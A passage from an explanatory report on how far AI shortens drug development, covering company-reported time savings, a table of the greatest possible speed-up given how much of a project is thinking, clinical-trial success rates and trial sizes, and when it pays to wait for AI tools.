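| Start of project to choice of a candidate (Insilico) | 2.5 to 4 years | 12 to 18 months |
| Choosing a dose for an asthma drug (Sanofi) | A separate study | No separate study, saving at least a year |
| Finding a target to starting clinical trials (Vert) | 5 to 7 years | Less than 2 years |

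Nearly all these figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and none comes from a controlled comparison. But in all of them, most of the savings come before clinical trials begin.

Bringing a drug to market usually takes 10 to 15 years, and nearly nine in ten candidates fail in trials. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that the first drug with both a target and a molecule chosen by AI completed a mid-stage trial in 2025, with promising results but only 71 patients. The number of AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing rose only from about 117 to 129 in the eight months to March 2026. Vert expects faster discovery to create a queue for trials, because there may not be enough patients to test all the new candidates.

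### How much of the path is thinking?

If thinking makes up a share p of a project's critical path and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 1 − p of the original time.

| Share of the path that is thinking | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 times |
| Half | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times |
| 99 in 100 | 100 times |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, the project would therefore take half as long. Thinking would have to take up nine tenths of the time for a project to go ten times as fast, the pace in Forethought's argument, unless AI also shortened the physical steps.

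Novo Nordisk's figures suggest that advanced AI can shorten the way to other hard technologies. The company cut 64 weeks of work to 12 by going from eight rounds of experiments to three and shortening each round from eight weeks to four. Most of the saving came from needing fewer rounds, which alone would have saved 40 weeks, and the shorter rounds saved the other 12. But the 52 weeks saved are only 7% to 10% of the usual time to market.

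Better predictions could save much more if they reduced failures in clinical trials. The investment data firm PitchBook forecasts that AI may raise a drug's overall chance of success from about 8% to 18%, according to BioSpace. Developers would then need five or six candidates per approved drug instead of 12 or 13. The forecast is highly speculative because AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials when PitchBook made it.

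More effective drugs would also be quicker to test. Amodei points out that many trials are large because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But the trial still has to last long enough for side effects to appear.

The rule for deciding when to build a tool first also applies to AI. If AI would make a ten-year project twice as fast, waiting for it saves time only if it arrives within five years. This assumes that the sponsor does nothing while waiting, which would usually be a mistake. AI companies are already paying to develop the tool, so the sponsor of another goal can spend its own money on long studies of patients, pilot plants and measurements that AI will need but can't produce by reasoning alone.
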